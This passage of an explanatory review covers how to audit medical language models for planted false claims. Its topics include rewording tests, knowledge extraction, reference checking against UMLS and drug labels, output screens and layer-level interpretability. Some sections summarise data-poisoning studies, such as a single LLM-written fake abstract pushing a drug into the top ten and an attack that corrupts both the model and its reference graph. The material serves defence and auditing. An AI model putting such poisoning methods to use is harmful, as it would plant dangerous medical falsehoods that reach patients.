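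The researchers think this is largely because people write less about contraindications than about uses. Across 574 drugs, Wikipedia articles mentioned 20.3% of the sampled uses but only 9.8% of the sampled contraindications, and PubMed abstracts had a similar gap. Official FDA drug labels mentioned both about equally often. Missing text can't be the full explanation, because even among the facts that Wikipedia mentions, the largest model got 84.2% of the uses right but only 40.0% of the contraindications. Rayeed and colleagues suggest that articles state a drug's uses up front but place its warnings deep in long lists.

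A harder version of the test used closely related diseases as the wrong answers and added the option "Not enough information to tell". On questions about contraindications, OLMo-2-7B rarely chose that option and gave a wrong answer 64.0% of the time. Granite-3.1-8B chose that option 67.5% of the time, answered only 12.8% of the questions correctly, and chose a wrong disease on the rest, about a fifth.

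Without the extra option, an auditor would probably have recorded many of Granite's non-answers as false claims. A negative LLD is ambiguous in the same way, because the model may have stored a false claim, or it may have stored nothing and the value may reflect how common the words are. A value that stays strongly negative after correcting for common words is better evidence of a stored falsehood. Contraindications will produce many negative values even in unpoisoned models, and they are also where a planted claim could do the most harm.

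### Asking the same question in other words

A model can give different answers to two questions that mean the same thing. In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) measured how often this happens in models that answer questions about chest X-rays. Because these models also interpret images, a change in answer may come from misreading the X-ray rather than from the model's stored medical knowledge.

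One study paired 26,850 yes-or-no questions about X-rays with 92,856 rewordings. GPT-4 wrote the rewordings, and GPT-5-mini kept only those that would have the same answer as the original for every possible X-ray. Depending on the model and the set of X-rays, rewording changed the answer in 3% to 37% of cases. The general-purpose models GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 changed their answers in 19.3% and 22.8% of cases on one set, but they were tested only on the 500 hardest questions.

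The share of answers that changed depended heavily on the kind of rewording. Swapping a term for a synonym, such as "collapsed lung" for "pneumothorax", changed 6% to 8% of answers, and rearranging the sentence changed 10% to 15%. Small changes in framing, such as asking "Is there any sign of X?" instead of "Is there X?", changed the most, at 25% to 35%. Arguably, the reworded question can be answered yes on weaker evidence, so a different answer is sometimes reasonable. A recheck of 500 of the pairs with Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a different verdict from GPT-5-mini's on 8.4% of them, so some of the changed answers may come from rewordings that changed the meaning.

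Consistent answers aren't necessarily good ones. When questions about whether a finding was present were reworded, MedGemma-27B, one of Google's medical models, changed its answer on 9.4% of them, and the smaller MedGemma-4B did so on 18.2%. But when the researchers replaced the X-ray with a blank grey image, the larger model kept the same answer 85.0% of the time, against 66.4% for the smaller one. Much of the larger model's consistency seems to come from answering the text and ignoring the image. The model that says "false" to every medical statement is an extreme case, since rewording never changes its answer.

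An auditor should use several wordings, but has to decide in advance how to combine the answers. Suppose a model normally gives the right answer about a drug but gives a false one on 10% of wordings, independently of one another. If the auditor tries five wordings and flags the claim whenever at least one answer is false, the auditor will flag this harmless model 41% of the time. Requiring at least three false answers lowers that to about 1%. But the stricter rule can miss more planted claims, because rewording can also hide them, as it often did in the poisoned GPT-4o. A sensible compromise is to pick out claims with the looser rule and then test those with many more wordings.

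### Asking for everything the model can state

*Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024) introduced GPTKB, a way to list a model's knowledge without preparing any claims in advance. The researcher gives the model a starting entity and asks for all the facts it can state about it, as subject-predicate-object triples. The model then identifies which objects in its answers are named entities, and each of these becomes the subject of a new request. The process repeats until no new entities appear or the researcher stops it.

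The first run used the American engineer Vannevar Bush as its starting subject and stopped ten steps from him. According to *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025), it extracted 101 million triples from GPT-4o-mini in 27 hours and cost $3,500.

Even a listing of that size may contain very little medicine. Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, examined a later run with 100 million triples from GPT-4.1 and estimated that about 75% of its statements were accurate. In a random sample of 1,000 entities, 60.0% fell under the humanities, 23.8% under the arts and 0.0% under health. Facts about people lead mostly to other people, places and works, so a crawl that starts from an engineer may take a long time to reach diseases.

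A list of triples also needs to make clear what each name refers to. In medicine, "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) had the model compare each new name with the names and descriptions of similar entries already in the list, and decide whether it referred to the same thing. The resulting list has 38.4 million triples, and people who checked a sample of 200 found 94.5% true. Part of the advantage over the earlier 75% may come from the descriptions. Without the description of a triple's subject, the share that an automatic judge rated true fell from 92.8% to 80.0%.

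For a medical audit, it makes more sense to start with a drug and stay on topic. *GPTKB Studio* (Giordano, Hu and Razniewski, 2026) presents a tool for this that works with almost any model and lets the user set the topic, starting entity and budget. An auditor could start from warfarin and limit the listing to blood thinners. The paper evaluates the tool on subjects such as ancient Babylon and the German stock index, so its performance on medicine is still unknown. The largest run, on Germany, took 6.3 days and produced 223,237 triples.

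In their evaluation, 78% of the decisions to merge a name into an existing entry were correct. Most of the errors joined things that were related but distinct, such as a general term for a sun god and the Babylonian god Shamash. In a medical listing, the same mistake could join two similar steroids and assign the contraindications of one to the other. The auditor would then find a false claim that the model never produced. The tool stores the evidence behind each merger, so the auditor can at least check it.

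In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to list everything they could state about general subjects from Wikipedia. They then compared the answers with Wikipedia and other web pages. The reference texts supported 84.4% of GPT-5.4's statements, but those statements covered only 26.4% of the facts in the reference set. No model covered more than 35%.

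Some of the missing facts were presumably never in the weights, but others were stored and not listed. When the researchers raised the amount of reasoning Claude Opus 4.6 does before it answers, its coverage rose from 17.2% to 30.6%, and the share of supported statements fell from 85.3% to 76.9%. The weights were the same in both cases, so the shorter listing had left out a good deal of stored knowledge. Raising the amount of reasoning had much less effect on GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A listing is therefore a lower bound on what a model has stored, and if a false claim is missing from it, that is weak evidence that the model hasn't stored the claim.

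The wording of the request matters here too. Asking for more facts per subject reduced the share of DeepSeek V3.2's statements that the references supported from 68.6% to between 49% and 55%. Giving the models a fixed list of permitted relations made their statements more accurate but reduced their number. For Llama 4 Scout, asking about one relation at a time worked considerably better than a single broad request. Asking separately about contraindications seems worth trying, because a general request for facts about a drug could easily miss them.

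Models also make up facts to fill a list. Giordano and Razniewski asked three models about 100 things that don't exist and explicitly told them to return an empty list for unknown subjects. GPT-5.4 still produced 213 triples about 22 of them, and Llama 4 Scout produced statements about 91. A false claim in a list may therefore be something the model made up on the spot and would not repeat. An auditor can estimate how common this is by mixing invented drug names into the requests, and can check each suspicious claim with direct questions and the LLD.

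### Ordinary errors, recall and reasoning

In *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models for hallucinations, meaning misleading model-generated medical content. In the median general-purpose model, 76.6% of responses were free of hallucinations, compared with 51.3% in the median model specialised for medicine.

These rates are probably higher than a patient would meet in ordinary use, because the tests are designed to provoke errors. Some present a wrong answer as correct and ask the model to assess it, or offer only wrong options. Others ask for the title of a paper from its PubMed number, which few doctors could give. The rates still indicate how many errors unrelated to poisoning an auditor may have to sort through. The specialised models' poor results are a particular problem because a hospital might well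 choose one of those models.

Physicians who reviewed the remaining errors attributed 64% to 72% of them to faulty reasoning rather than gaps in knowledge. An audit needs to treat the two kinds of error differently. Suppose a model approves metformin for the patient with an eGFR of 22. The auditor can ask separately for the eGFR below which the drug is contraindicated. If the model's answer is 30, which is correct, it has stored the right claim but failed to apply it, and editing that claim in the weights would not fix the error. If the answer is 15, the stored claim is false, and the auditor can try to trace it.

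Reasoning can also hide a false claim, because the model may correct a stored falsehood before giving its final answer. Kim and colleagues found that asking models to think step by step generally reduced hallucinations. For an audit, it is better to ask for an immediate answer first and then repeat the question with reasoning allowed.

Web search and other lookups need to be off as well. When Li and colleagues supplied GPT-4o with relevant facts from their own collection, its accuracy on true statements rose from 64% to 99%, but this tested how well the model used the text it was given rather than what it had stored. A model that recalls every relevant fact correctly and still gives bad advice may reason poorly, but it may also have been poisoned, since poisoning can change a model's decisions while leaving its factual answers intact.

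## Checking the answers against medical reference sources

After questioning a model, the auditor still has to check whether its statements are correct. A pharmacist could check a few dozen claims about metformin against the drug label in an afternoon, but checking 200,000 statements requires a program. Most such programs extract claims from the text, match the terms in each claim to entries in a reference source, look up how the reference relates those entries, and decide whether the claim passes.

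Suppose the model writes, "Metformin is a good first choice for type 2 diabetes, but patients should stop taking it if their eGFR falls below 30." A good program extracts two claims: (metformin, treats, type 2 diabetes) and (metformin, contraindicated in, eGFR below 30). The first is easy to look up. For the second, the reference may list only "severe kidney impairment" with no number, so the program has to match an eGFR below 30 to that term. Otherwise, a correct and important warning will look unsupported.

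### Extracting the claim

The older tools for splitting text into claims were built for biographies, where a sentence usually states a simple fact about one person, but medical answers are full of advice and conditional statements. *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from one of these tools, FActScore, which was given a sentence telling a patient that doctors may suggest a specialist if the tests are rare or uncommon. FActScore produced the claims "The tests are rare" and "The tests are uncommon", which the sentence didn't make, and a third claim about seeing a specialist that left out the "if" clause.

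The researchers labelled the claims from three answers by hand, which is a tiny sample. Only 14 of FActScore's 75 claims were usable, against 28 of 39 for their own method, which gives the extracting model the surrounding text and some medical examples. A third tool, VeriScore, got 9 out of 10 right, but it extracted very little and returned no claims for 15% of a larger set of 300 answers. For an auditor looking for planted claims, missing a claim seems worse than garbling it, because the auditor can investigate a false alarm caused by a garbled claim, but a claim that the tool never extracts goes unchecked.

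Reducing an answer to a simple claim can drop the dose. "Take 500 mg of paracetamol for a mild headache" and "Take 2,000 mg of paracetamol for a mild headache" both become (paracetamol, treats, headache), which is true, so the check misses the overdose. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether another kind of reference, a list of grading criteria for each question, does better. They had a language model insert a single error into medical answers and scored both versions. The most common result was a tie. Wrong doses and thresholds were among the errors that the criteria caught least often, although the clinicians who reviewed a sample strongly agreed that such errors could change a patient's care. Whoever writes the criteria can't list every wrong number in advance. A check on doses therefore needs a claim format that includes the dose and a reference that records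 the permitted range.

Patient subgroups cause similar problems. *MedRAGChecker* (2026) gives the example claim that aspirin is safe for children with viral infections. This claim is dangerous because doctors link aspirin in these children to Reye's syndrome, a rare illness that damages the brain and liver. If the extractor keeps only "aspirin is safe", many texts about adults will support it. Even with the full claim, a program that searches for relevant passages may fetch a general one about aspirin and accept the claim based on it. *MedRAGChecker* therefore also checks a knowledge graph, where the contraindication may have its own entry, and combines the result with that of the passage check.

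Many extractors are language models, which can make mistakes of their own. *GraphMERT* (2025) reports that a model asked to write triples with UMLS relations misinterpreted the relations and regularly reversed their direction, even with several examples in the prompt. Such a reversal would turn "metformin may cause lactic acidosis" into "lactic acidosis may cause metformin", which no reference will support. The model also seemed to rely heavily on its own background knowledge. In an audit, this could hide false answers, because the extractor might replace them with correct ones.

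### Matching the terms

A reference may have an entry for "lung carcinoma" but none for "lung cancer". A program that compares spellings will miss the entry and may report a true statement about lung cancer as unsupported. One solution is a long list of synonyms. Another is an embedding model, which turns each term into a list of numbers. Terms with similar meanings get similar numbers, so the program can pick the entry whose numbers are closest.

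The Nature Medicine study by Alber and colleagues, *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), used embeddings to match statements to triples, but the method mishandled the word "not". The program matched "aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke" (a stroke caused by bleeding) to the triple "aspirin may treat hemorrhagic stroke". The graph doesn't contain that triple, so the program would have marked the statement false, although it is true. The team added a step that detects negation and reverses the verdict. They also made the program prefer exact matches when available, which raised the share of harmful triples it caught from 74% to 81% but lowered precision by about three percentage points.

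Abbreviations and units are harder, because the right match depends on who is writing. Artsi and colleagues point out that "OD" means "once daily" in Britain but "right eye" in North America, and that "AF" can stand for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, or for "afebrile", meaning without a fever. Laboratories report HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, as a percentage in the United States and in mmol/mol in Europe. A result of 6.5% is equivalent to 48 mmol/mol, but a program that compares only the numbers will find a large discrepancy.

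In their review of how researchers use UMLS, Zeng and colleagues at the University of Bologna checked by hand 219 links between short exam answers and UMLS concepts. Two widely used programs, MetaMap and scispaCy, had made the links. Only 35.6% of MetaMap's links and 46.7% of scispaCy's were correct. The rest were wrong or too generic to be useful. MetaMap found at least one correct concept for all 40 answers, and scispaCy did for 36, so a careful second step could in principle pick out the correct links. The sample came from only ten questions, and short exam answers give a program little context, so the programs may do better on longer text.

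The released code of several question-answering systems also obscures failed matches by inserting a placeholder. It uses the amino acid serine if nothing in the question matched, and ethanol if nothing in the answer did. An audit program that did this would look up a relation with ethanol and report the result as if it were about the patient's drug. It should instead record the term as unmatched and leave it for a person to check.

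### Contradicted or merely missing

With both terms matched, the program can look for the relation. Sometimes two entries in the reference are linked only through a chain of other entries. *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (2025) uses such chains, which it calls knowledge paths, to judge claims. For example, (warfarin, is a, anticoagulant) and (anticoagulant, may cause, bleeding) form a two-step path that supports the claim that warfarin may cause bleeding. But long paths are weak evidence, because a long enough path connects almost any two medical concepts. Starting from the concepts in a typical research question, Zeng and colleagues at Bologna reached thousands of UMLS concepts within two steps and more than a million within five.

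Alber and colleagues' program treats a claim as false when the lookup finds nothing. According to the supplement to their study, biomedical knowledge graphs contain almost no negative facts, apart from relations such as "contraindicated in" that are negative by meaning. For example, the graph has no triple stating that aspirin doesn't treat hemorrhagic stroke. The program therefore has to treat a missing triple as a denial, although it could equally mean that nobody has added the fact yet.

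An entry contradicts a claim only if the two can't both be true. The team listed relations that exclude each other. For example, a drug contraindicated in a disease could not also treat it. They left the list out of the final version because writing it by hand becomes impractical for graphs with many relations, and in tests it hardly changed the results. Such lists can also be medically wrong. Theirs marks "may cause" and "may treat" as incompatible, but common painkillers treat headaches and, taken too often, cause them.

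An audit is better with three possible verdicts, such as the "supported", "contradicted" and "unaddressed" used in *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026). The drug label contradicts a model's claim that a patient with an eGFR of 22 may take metformin, and an auditor can act on that. If the reference doesn't address a claim, the next step is to try another.

The auditor can't ignore the unaddressed claims, though, because an invented falsehood is likely to be among them. No medical database has an entry stating that bixonimania doesn't exist. A reference is most likely to contradict a planted claim outright when the claim reverses a well-known fact, such as a contraindication.

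Huang and colleagues' results show how much the verdict depends on the reference. They took 300 doctors' replies to patients on Reddit, had a language model reword them to sound friendlier, and checked the claims in the reworded answers. The table shows the average share of an answer's claims that passed, with a row for each of the three extraction methods and a column for each of four references. Two of the references are a language model's own judgement.

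| Extraction method | GPT-4o | OpenBioLLM (a medical model) | The doctor's original reply | Medical literature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 32% | 84% | 81% | 45% |
| MedScore | 70% | 95% | 93% | 63% |
| VeriScore | 82% | 94% | 94% | 65% |

Every column scores the same answers, so the differences between columns come from how the answers were checked. The literature column is low mainly because the search found no passage to support some true claims, either because the collection had none or because the search missed it. By contrast, the program accepted claims that were too general because so many passages were loosely relevant to them. OpenBioLLM passed 84% of FActScore's claims, although most of those in the hand-labelled sample were unusable, so it seems to accept nearly any medical claim. Another reason not to use a language model as the reference is that it may have learned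 the same false claim from the same web pages as the model being audited.

### What UMLS contains and what it leaves out

UMLS is the obvious first choice of reference because it is so large. Its 2025AB release combines 190 vocabularies in 29 languages and has 17.39 million names, about five per concept. This makes it very good for matching synonyms. It records that "lung cancer" and "lung carcinoma" can refer to the same disease, and a single concept may have dozens of names. It also assigns each concept one or more of about 130 semantic types, such as "Disease or Syndrome", which helps a program detect when it has matched a drug name to a gene.

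But the US National Library of Medicine designed UMLS to connect vocabularies, not to serve as a textbook. Each source vocabulary keeps its own meanings and relations, and the 2025AB release contains 1,037 kinds of relation. Some of these relations state medical facts, but many only place a term in a hierarchy. Alber and colleagues tried UMLS as the reference for their screen and found no path in the graph from appendicitis to appendectomy, the operation that treats it. With UMLS as its reference, the screen recognised only about 11% of the true, harmless relations in their test.

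When UMLS replaced the preferred graph, BIOS, the screen caught 92% of harmful triples instead of 81%, but its precision, the share of flagged triples that were actually harmful, fell from 80% to 55%. It caught more harmful claims because it flagged nearly everything. An auditor therefore needs to know how many true claims a check flags, as well as how many false ones it catches.

Some of these gaps may arise because researchers use only part of UMLS. Zeng and colleagues at Bologna reviewed 25 studies that used UMLS to help language models with medical questions. Nearly all used only two of its 23 tables, the ones for names and relations, and ignored the others, including definitions and semantic types. Many kept just one or two source vocabularies. In the reviewers' test, keeping only DrugBank and the Disease Database left about one linked concept per exam question, compared with nearly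 68 for the full collection. A UMLS graph without RxNorm or DrugBank lacks the data to answer questions about drug names and doses.

The review also found that 84% of the studies don't name the UMLS release they used. The other four each name a different release, with between 3.4 and 4.7 million concepts. If two auditors check the same model against UMLS and get different lists of false claims, they can't find out why without knowing which release, tables and filters each of them used. The true and false labels in the Medical Knowledge Judgment dataset also depend on these choices, because they come from UMLS triples.

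Zeng and colleagues go further and doubt whether UMLS helped the older question-answering systems at all. They retrained one of them, QA-GNN, on graphs from four UMLS releases and two subsets, and its accuracy on US medical exam questions stayed between 37.5% and 38.7%. With an empty graph it scored 37.4%. A second system did somewhat worse without a graph, but the QA-GNN result shows that a good exam score doesn't prove a program is using its reference.

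It makes sense to use UMLS to match names and to take the relations from sources written to state them, such as drug labels and guidelines. The drawback of these sources is that they keep changing.

### Guidelines that change

Zeng and colleagues at the University of Minnesota (a different group from the UMLS reviewers) collected 1,709 changes to recommendations from successive versions of clinical guidelines. Only 541 added something new. Most of the others altered existing advice: 152 changed a dose or schedule, 149 changed the strength or certainty of a recommendation, and others moved a threshold or widened or narrowed the group of patients covered.

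A reference without dates handles changes in medical advice badly. A knowledge graph built from decades of papers may contain both the old advice and the new, so a model's answer passes if it agrees with either. A graph built only from current guidelines flags the old advice but doesn't show that it was once correct. It is probably best to store each recommendation with its dates, issuing body and country, and to check claims against both the previous and current versions. If a claim matches the previous version exactly, the most likely explanation is outdated training text.

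The Minnesota results suggest some caution about having a language model read the new guideline and do the checking. When the researchers supplied both the old recommendation and the updated evidence, the strongest of 14 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the change in 98.0% of cases but worked it fully into its own recommendation in only 77.9%. The small model Qwen3-4B had particular trouble when new advice replaced old advice entirely, recognising 94.5% of these replacements but fully incorporating only 41.1%. In a sample that two clinicians reviewed, 61 of 144 incompletely updated answers were clinically wrong.

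These models were writing advice, and judging someone else's claim may be easier. But the results show what half-updated answers typically look like. Qwen3-4B kept outdated content in 10.7% of answers where only the strength or certainty of a recommendation had changed, and in 3.0% where the guideline had added something new. One sentence can have the right drug but the old patient group. A checker that issues one verdict per sentence has to mark all of it right or wrong, so it is better to check the drug, dose and patient group separately.

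### When the reference itself is poisoned

The references described so far were incomplete or out of date, but no one had tampered with them. In *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models* (2024), Yang, Xu and colleagues tested whether someone could corrupt a reference on purpose. They used a knowledge graph that a program had built by extracting relations between drugs, diseases and genes from 3,818,528 paper abstracts. Scientists use such graphs to look for drugs that might treat a disease, and a second program ranks the drugs by how relevant they seem.

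The researchers had a language model write one fake abstract promoting a drug for a chosen disease and mixed it in with the real ones. For 71.3% of drug–disease pairs, this abstract moved the drug from the top 1,000 into the top ten. When they inserted one false link directly into the graph, the share of promoted drugs that ranked first for the target disease rose from 0.3% to 48.2%.

A strict filter for suspicious links weakened the attack considerably but also removed many real links. A defence based on GPT-4 let 78.2% of the fake abstracts through even at a strict setting. Graphs built from preprints, which researchers post online before peer review, were easier to corrupt than graphs built from peer-reviewed papers. Rare or new drugs were easier to promote than common ones. Larger and more varied graphs were harder to corrupt.

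Yang and colleagues measured a drug's rank, whereas an audit usually checks whether a triple is in the graph. One fake abstract may be enough to add a false triple if the program that builds the graph accepts a relation from a single source. BIOS, the graph Alber and colleagues used to screen outputs, is also built by a program that extracts relations from PubMed papers and abstracts. A similar attack on it therefore looks possible, though no one has reported one.

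The worst case for an auditor is an attack that corrupts both the model and the reference. A fake paper on the open web can end up in a model's training data and in a literature-based graph. The model then repeats the false claim, the graph confirms it, and the check passes. This partly happened in the bixonimania hoax, where the fake disease entered the scientific literature, according to the American Council on Science and Health's *Should you trust an AI doctor?* (2026). Drug labels are safer against this kind of attack because a regulator has to approve them. For claims that no label covers, the auditor can at least require support from two sources that don't draw on the same papers.

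### Screening answers before anyone reads them

A hospital can run the same lookup on every answer a model gives and hold back the ones that fail. In Alber and colleagues' version, GPT-4 rewrites the model's answer as triples, the embedding model finds the nearest entries among the 21,706 concepts in the BIOS graph, and the program flags triples that the graph doesn't contain. The screen works without access to the model's weights, so it can also check commercial models.

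The screen's precision of about 80% depends on the test containing a lot of harmful text. The published recall, precision and accuracy imply that about 71% of the test passages were harmful and that the screen flagged about 56% of the harmless ones. In a hospital, where most answers are presumably harmless, a screen with that error rate would hold back more than half of the harmless answers.

Nearly all the program's errors probably come from misreading real text and from true facts that the graph lacks, rather than from the lookup itself. When the team skipped the text and gave the program triples taken straight from the graph, along with scrambled versions of them, it caught 98.8% of the false ones and wrongly flagged almost none of the true ones. Better extractors and larger references should reduce both kinds of error, and the GPT-4 used in that study is now an old model.

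Checking answers against search results instead of a fixed graph has given a similar pattern. Farrow and colleagues tried this on 380 of the altered answers that their grading criteria had failed to distinguish from the originals. Their program turned each claim into a search query and checked whether the results supported it. It extracted the inserted error as a claim in 88.7% of cases and flagged it in 87.5% of those, so it caught about 78% overall. It also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers. Some of these flags may be correct, because nobody had checked the originals for mistakes.

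An auditor would learn little about the model from even a perfect screen. Blocking an answer doesn't change the weights, so anyone who runs the model without the screen will get the false claim again. The blocked statement may also have come from a web page or a hidden instruction rather than from the weights. If the screen blocks nothing, the weights may still contain false claims, because perhaps no user has asked about the affected drug yet. A log of blocked answers is still useful as a list of claims to test on the model directly.

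### How many flagged claims would be planted

Suppose an auditor checks 10,000 of a model's claims, 10 of which are planted. The check catches 9 of the 10. Among the other 9,990 claims, 15% are ordinary errors, and the check flags all of these too. These numbers are illustrative, because no one knows how many planted claims a real medical model contains, and the rate of ordinary errors varies widely with the model and the subject.

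The honest errors come to 0.15 × 9,990, or about 1,499 claims. With the 9 planted ones, the auditor has about 1,500 flagged claims, and the planted share is

9 / (9 + 1,499) ≈ 0.6%.

An auditor would have to pick about 170 flagged claims at random, on average, to find a planted one. Planted claims are six times as concentrated among the flagged claims as in the original list, where they made up 0.1%, but more than 99% of the flagged claims are ordinary errors.

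The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the check never flags a true claim. If it wrongly flagged 5% of the roughly 8,500 true claims, the list would grow by about 425 and the planted share would fall below 0.5%. Even without these false flags, catching the tenth planted claim would still leave the share under 0.7%. A more accurate model would help much more. If honest errors fell to 1%, the auditor would have about 109 flagged claims, and 9 of them, or 8%, would be planted.

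A medical reference source contains no information about how the model learned its claims, so a mismatch is evidence that the model is wrong, but not that anyone tampered with it.

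## Locating medical knowledge in the layers of a network

When a model gives a false answer, such as approving metformin for a patient with an eGFR of 22, an auditor who has the weights can look for the layers that the answer depends on. If the auditor knew where the network stored the claim behind that answer, they could study that part closely or compare it with the same part of an earlier version.

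*Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models* (Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo, 2025) looks for medical knowledge in five open models. It combines the results of four methods into a map of each model, showing which layers seem to deal with patients' ages, symptoms, diseases, drugs and doses. It gives the most detail for Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta with 70 billion weights in 80 layers, numbered 0 to 79. Each layer has almost a billion weights, so even a correct map would leave a great many weights to search.

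### Clustering, saliency and layer removal

Clustering shows whether a layer's activations group related things together. The researchers ran short sentences such as "A patient takes Atorvastatin" through the model, one for each drug, and recorded the activations at each layer. They reduced each long list of activations to 30 numbers with UMAP, a program that tries to keep similar lists close together. Then they checked whether drugs with the same label, such as the same medical specialty, ended up near each other. They measured this with the silhouette score, which for one sentence is

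s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is the average distance to the other sentences with the same label and b is the average distance to the nearest group with a different label. If a is 2 and b is 3, the score is 0.33. A score near 0 means that the groups overlap, and a negative one means that the sentence sits closer to another group than to its own.

The assumption is that a layer which groups drugs sensibly is one where the network handles knowledge about them. But related drugs often have similar names, so a layer might group atorvastatin and simvastatin because of their spelling. Some clusters also have no obvious meaning. When the researchers varied the dose of potassium chloride from a recommended 1,500 mg to a deadly 20,000 mg, the activations formed two groups early in the network. These groups did not match the model's answers about whether the patient would survive, and the researchers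 say they don't understand why.

Gradient saliency measures how much a model's loss on a known answer would change if each weight changed slightly, which is the same calculation used in training. For example, the question might be which drug to give a patient with high LDL cholesterol and diseased arteries, with atorvastatin as the expected answer. The researchers average the results over all the weights in each layer and treat layers with high averages as places where the knowledge is stored. However, the loss can be sensitive to a weight for other reasons, such as the weight affecting nearly everything the model writes. A fact that depends on a few thousand weights would also barely change an average over almost a billion.

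Removing a layer is the crudest of the tests. Each layer adds its output to the numbers it receives, so the researchers can skip a layer by passing those numbers on unchanged. They then ask the model a question, such as what the side effects of metformin are, and GPT-4o grades how much worse the answer has become, from 1 (no worse) to 10 (gibberish). The test counts any damage as a loss of medical knowledge, but removing a layer that the model needs for writing grammatical English would also get a 10. The test can also miss layers that store medical knowledge, because if two layers can each supply a fact, removing either one does no harm and neither looks important.

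### Activation patching

Activation patching is more precise because it compares two nearly identical prompts and changes only one part of the network at a time. In one of Marinescu and colleagues' examples, the "clean" prompt describes a patient with chest pain and shortness of breath, and the expected diagnosis is angina. The "corrupted" prompt replaces shortness of breath with coughing, which changes the expected diagnosis to pneumonia. The researchers run the model on both prompts and save the activations from the clean run. They then run the corrupted prompt again, but replace the output of one layer's attention heads (which move information from one token to another) or MLP block with the saved output. If this shifts the model's output towards angina, the replaced activations carried information that affects the diagnosis.

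The score uses logits, the raw numbers from which the model computes its probabilities. LD is the logit of "Angina" minus the logit of "Pneumonia", which for answers of one token is the same as the log-likelihood difference between them. The patching effect is

P = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted).

Suppose LD is 3 in the clean run, where the model assigns angina about 20 times the probability of pneumonia, and −2 in the corrupted run, where pneumonia is about 7 times as probable as angina. If patching one layer raises the corrupted run's LD to 1, the effect is (1 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.6. A patch that leaves LD at −2 scores 0, and one that restores it to 3 scores 1.

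The two prompts differ in a symptom, so the patched activations may carry only the information that the patient is short of breath. The association between breathlessness and angina could be in the weights of a later layer. A score of 0.6 therefore doesn't mean that the layer stores 60% of what the model knows about angina. To use the score to locate a fact, an auditor has to assume that the layer supplying the decisive signal also stores that fact.

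Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, object to this assumption. A component can look important in activation patching because it collects or amplifies signals from earlier layers, even if its own weights contain little of the relevant ability. They instead copy weights, moving one component's weights from a further-trained version of a model into the base model and measuring how much of the difference in behaviour moves with them. They tested this on instruction following. The weights that seemed to be the source of the ability were in early layers, while attention heads in the middle layers mostly gathered the signal and passed it on.

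### The map of Llama 3.3 70B

The table's middle column gives the locations on Marinescu and colleagues' map. The last column gives the layer where the same model scored best on their summary measure for each kind of knowledge.

| Knowledge | Layers on the map | Best single layer |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0–5 | 3 (how well a straight-line fit recovers the age) |
| Symptoms | 0–9 and 15–40 | 63 (clustering) |
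| Diseases | 0–5 or 27–37 | 58 (clustering) |
| Drugs | 15–45 | 78 (clustering by specialty), 75 (by how the drug works) |
| Dosage | Probably 0–40, but inconclusive | 79 (patching) |

The researchers conclude that Llama 3.3 70B stores most of its medical knowledge in the first half of its layers. The best clustering, however, is in the last third. For clustering, their map marks the layers where the score rises fastest rather than where it is highest, so the two can differ. This is defensible because a fast rise may show where the network adds the information, while a high score further on may only show that it is still there. But marking the peaks would have put symptoms, diseases and drugs near the end of the network. The groups overlap heavily even at the peaks, where the silhouette score is 0.19 for symptoms, 0.16 for diseases and 0.19 for drugs grouped by specialty.

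For saliency, layer removal and patching, the researchers smoothed the scores across neighbouring layers and marked the layers above the 75th percentile. An interval had to include at least two adjacent layers, and each method could have up to three intervals. This rule is likely to find an interval in any data. About 20 of 80 layers are always in the top quarter, whether their scores are ten times the others or 1% higher, and smoothing makes those layers likely to be adjacent. The rule for clustering picks the steepest average rise over three layers, so it will also nearly always find an interval.

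Agreement between such different methods does make a location more credible, as the researchers argue, but some agreement will occur by chance. If three methods each marked a quarter of the 80 layers at random, at least one would mark about 46 layers (58%), and at least two would agree on about 12 (16%). By comparison, the ranges on the map cover 36 layers for symptoms and 31 for drugs. Running the same procedure on questions about an unrelated subject, such as football, would show how much of the map is specific to medicine.

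The methods also use different questions, so a disagreement between them is hard to interpret. In the drug prompts, the clustering prompt only mentions that a patient takes a drug, the saliency prompt requires the model to choose a treatment, the layer-removal prompt concerns side effects, and the patching prompts have Adderall and sertraline as their answers. A model could well use different layers to recognise a drug's name and to recall its side effects, and the methods would then disagree even if each were right.

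Dosage gave the least convincing results. Saliency and patching both pointed to layers in the first half of the network, but to different ones, and clustering gave no evidence because the researchers had no clear way to score it. The patching prompts gave a patient either 5 mg or 100 mg of amlodipine, a blood pressure drug, and the model had to answer "stable" or "dead". Patching scores normally lie between 0 and 1, but Llama's best was 2.64 and its average over all layers was 2.20. Qwen-32B's best was 7.33, with a standard deviation of 12.29.

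Scores like these typically arise when the model gives almost the same answer to both prompts, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. If LD is −2.0 in the clean run and −2.1 in the corrupted run, a patch that shifts it by 0.3 gets a score of 3. Llama's average score is also so close to its best that the test hardly distinguishes the layers.

### How the other models differ

For Qwen-32B and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, most of the analyses pointed to the second half of the layers rather than the first half, as in Llama. An auditor therefore can't use a map of where one model stores medical knowledge to locate it in another.

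In some middle layers of Google's Gemma 3 27B and its medical version, MedGemma 27B, the activations for many different prompts collapsed into a few tight clumps, then spread out again in later layers. Both models' silhouette scores for symptoms were negative at every layer, so the clustering method revealed little about where they store knowledge of symptoms. Removing layers also severely damaged these two models' answers, but did less damage to the other models' answers. This difference probably reflects how much each network depends on individual layers more than where it stores medical knowledge.

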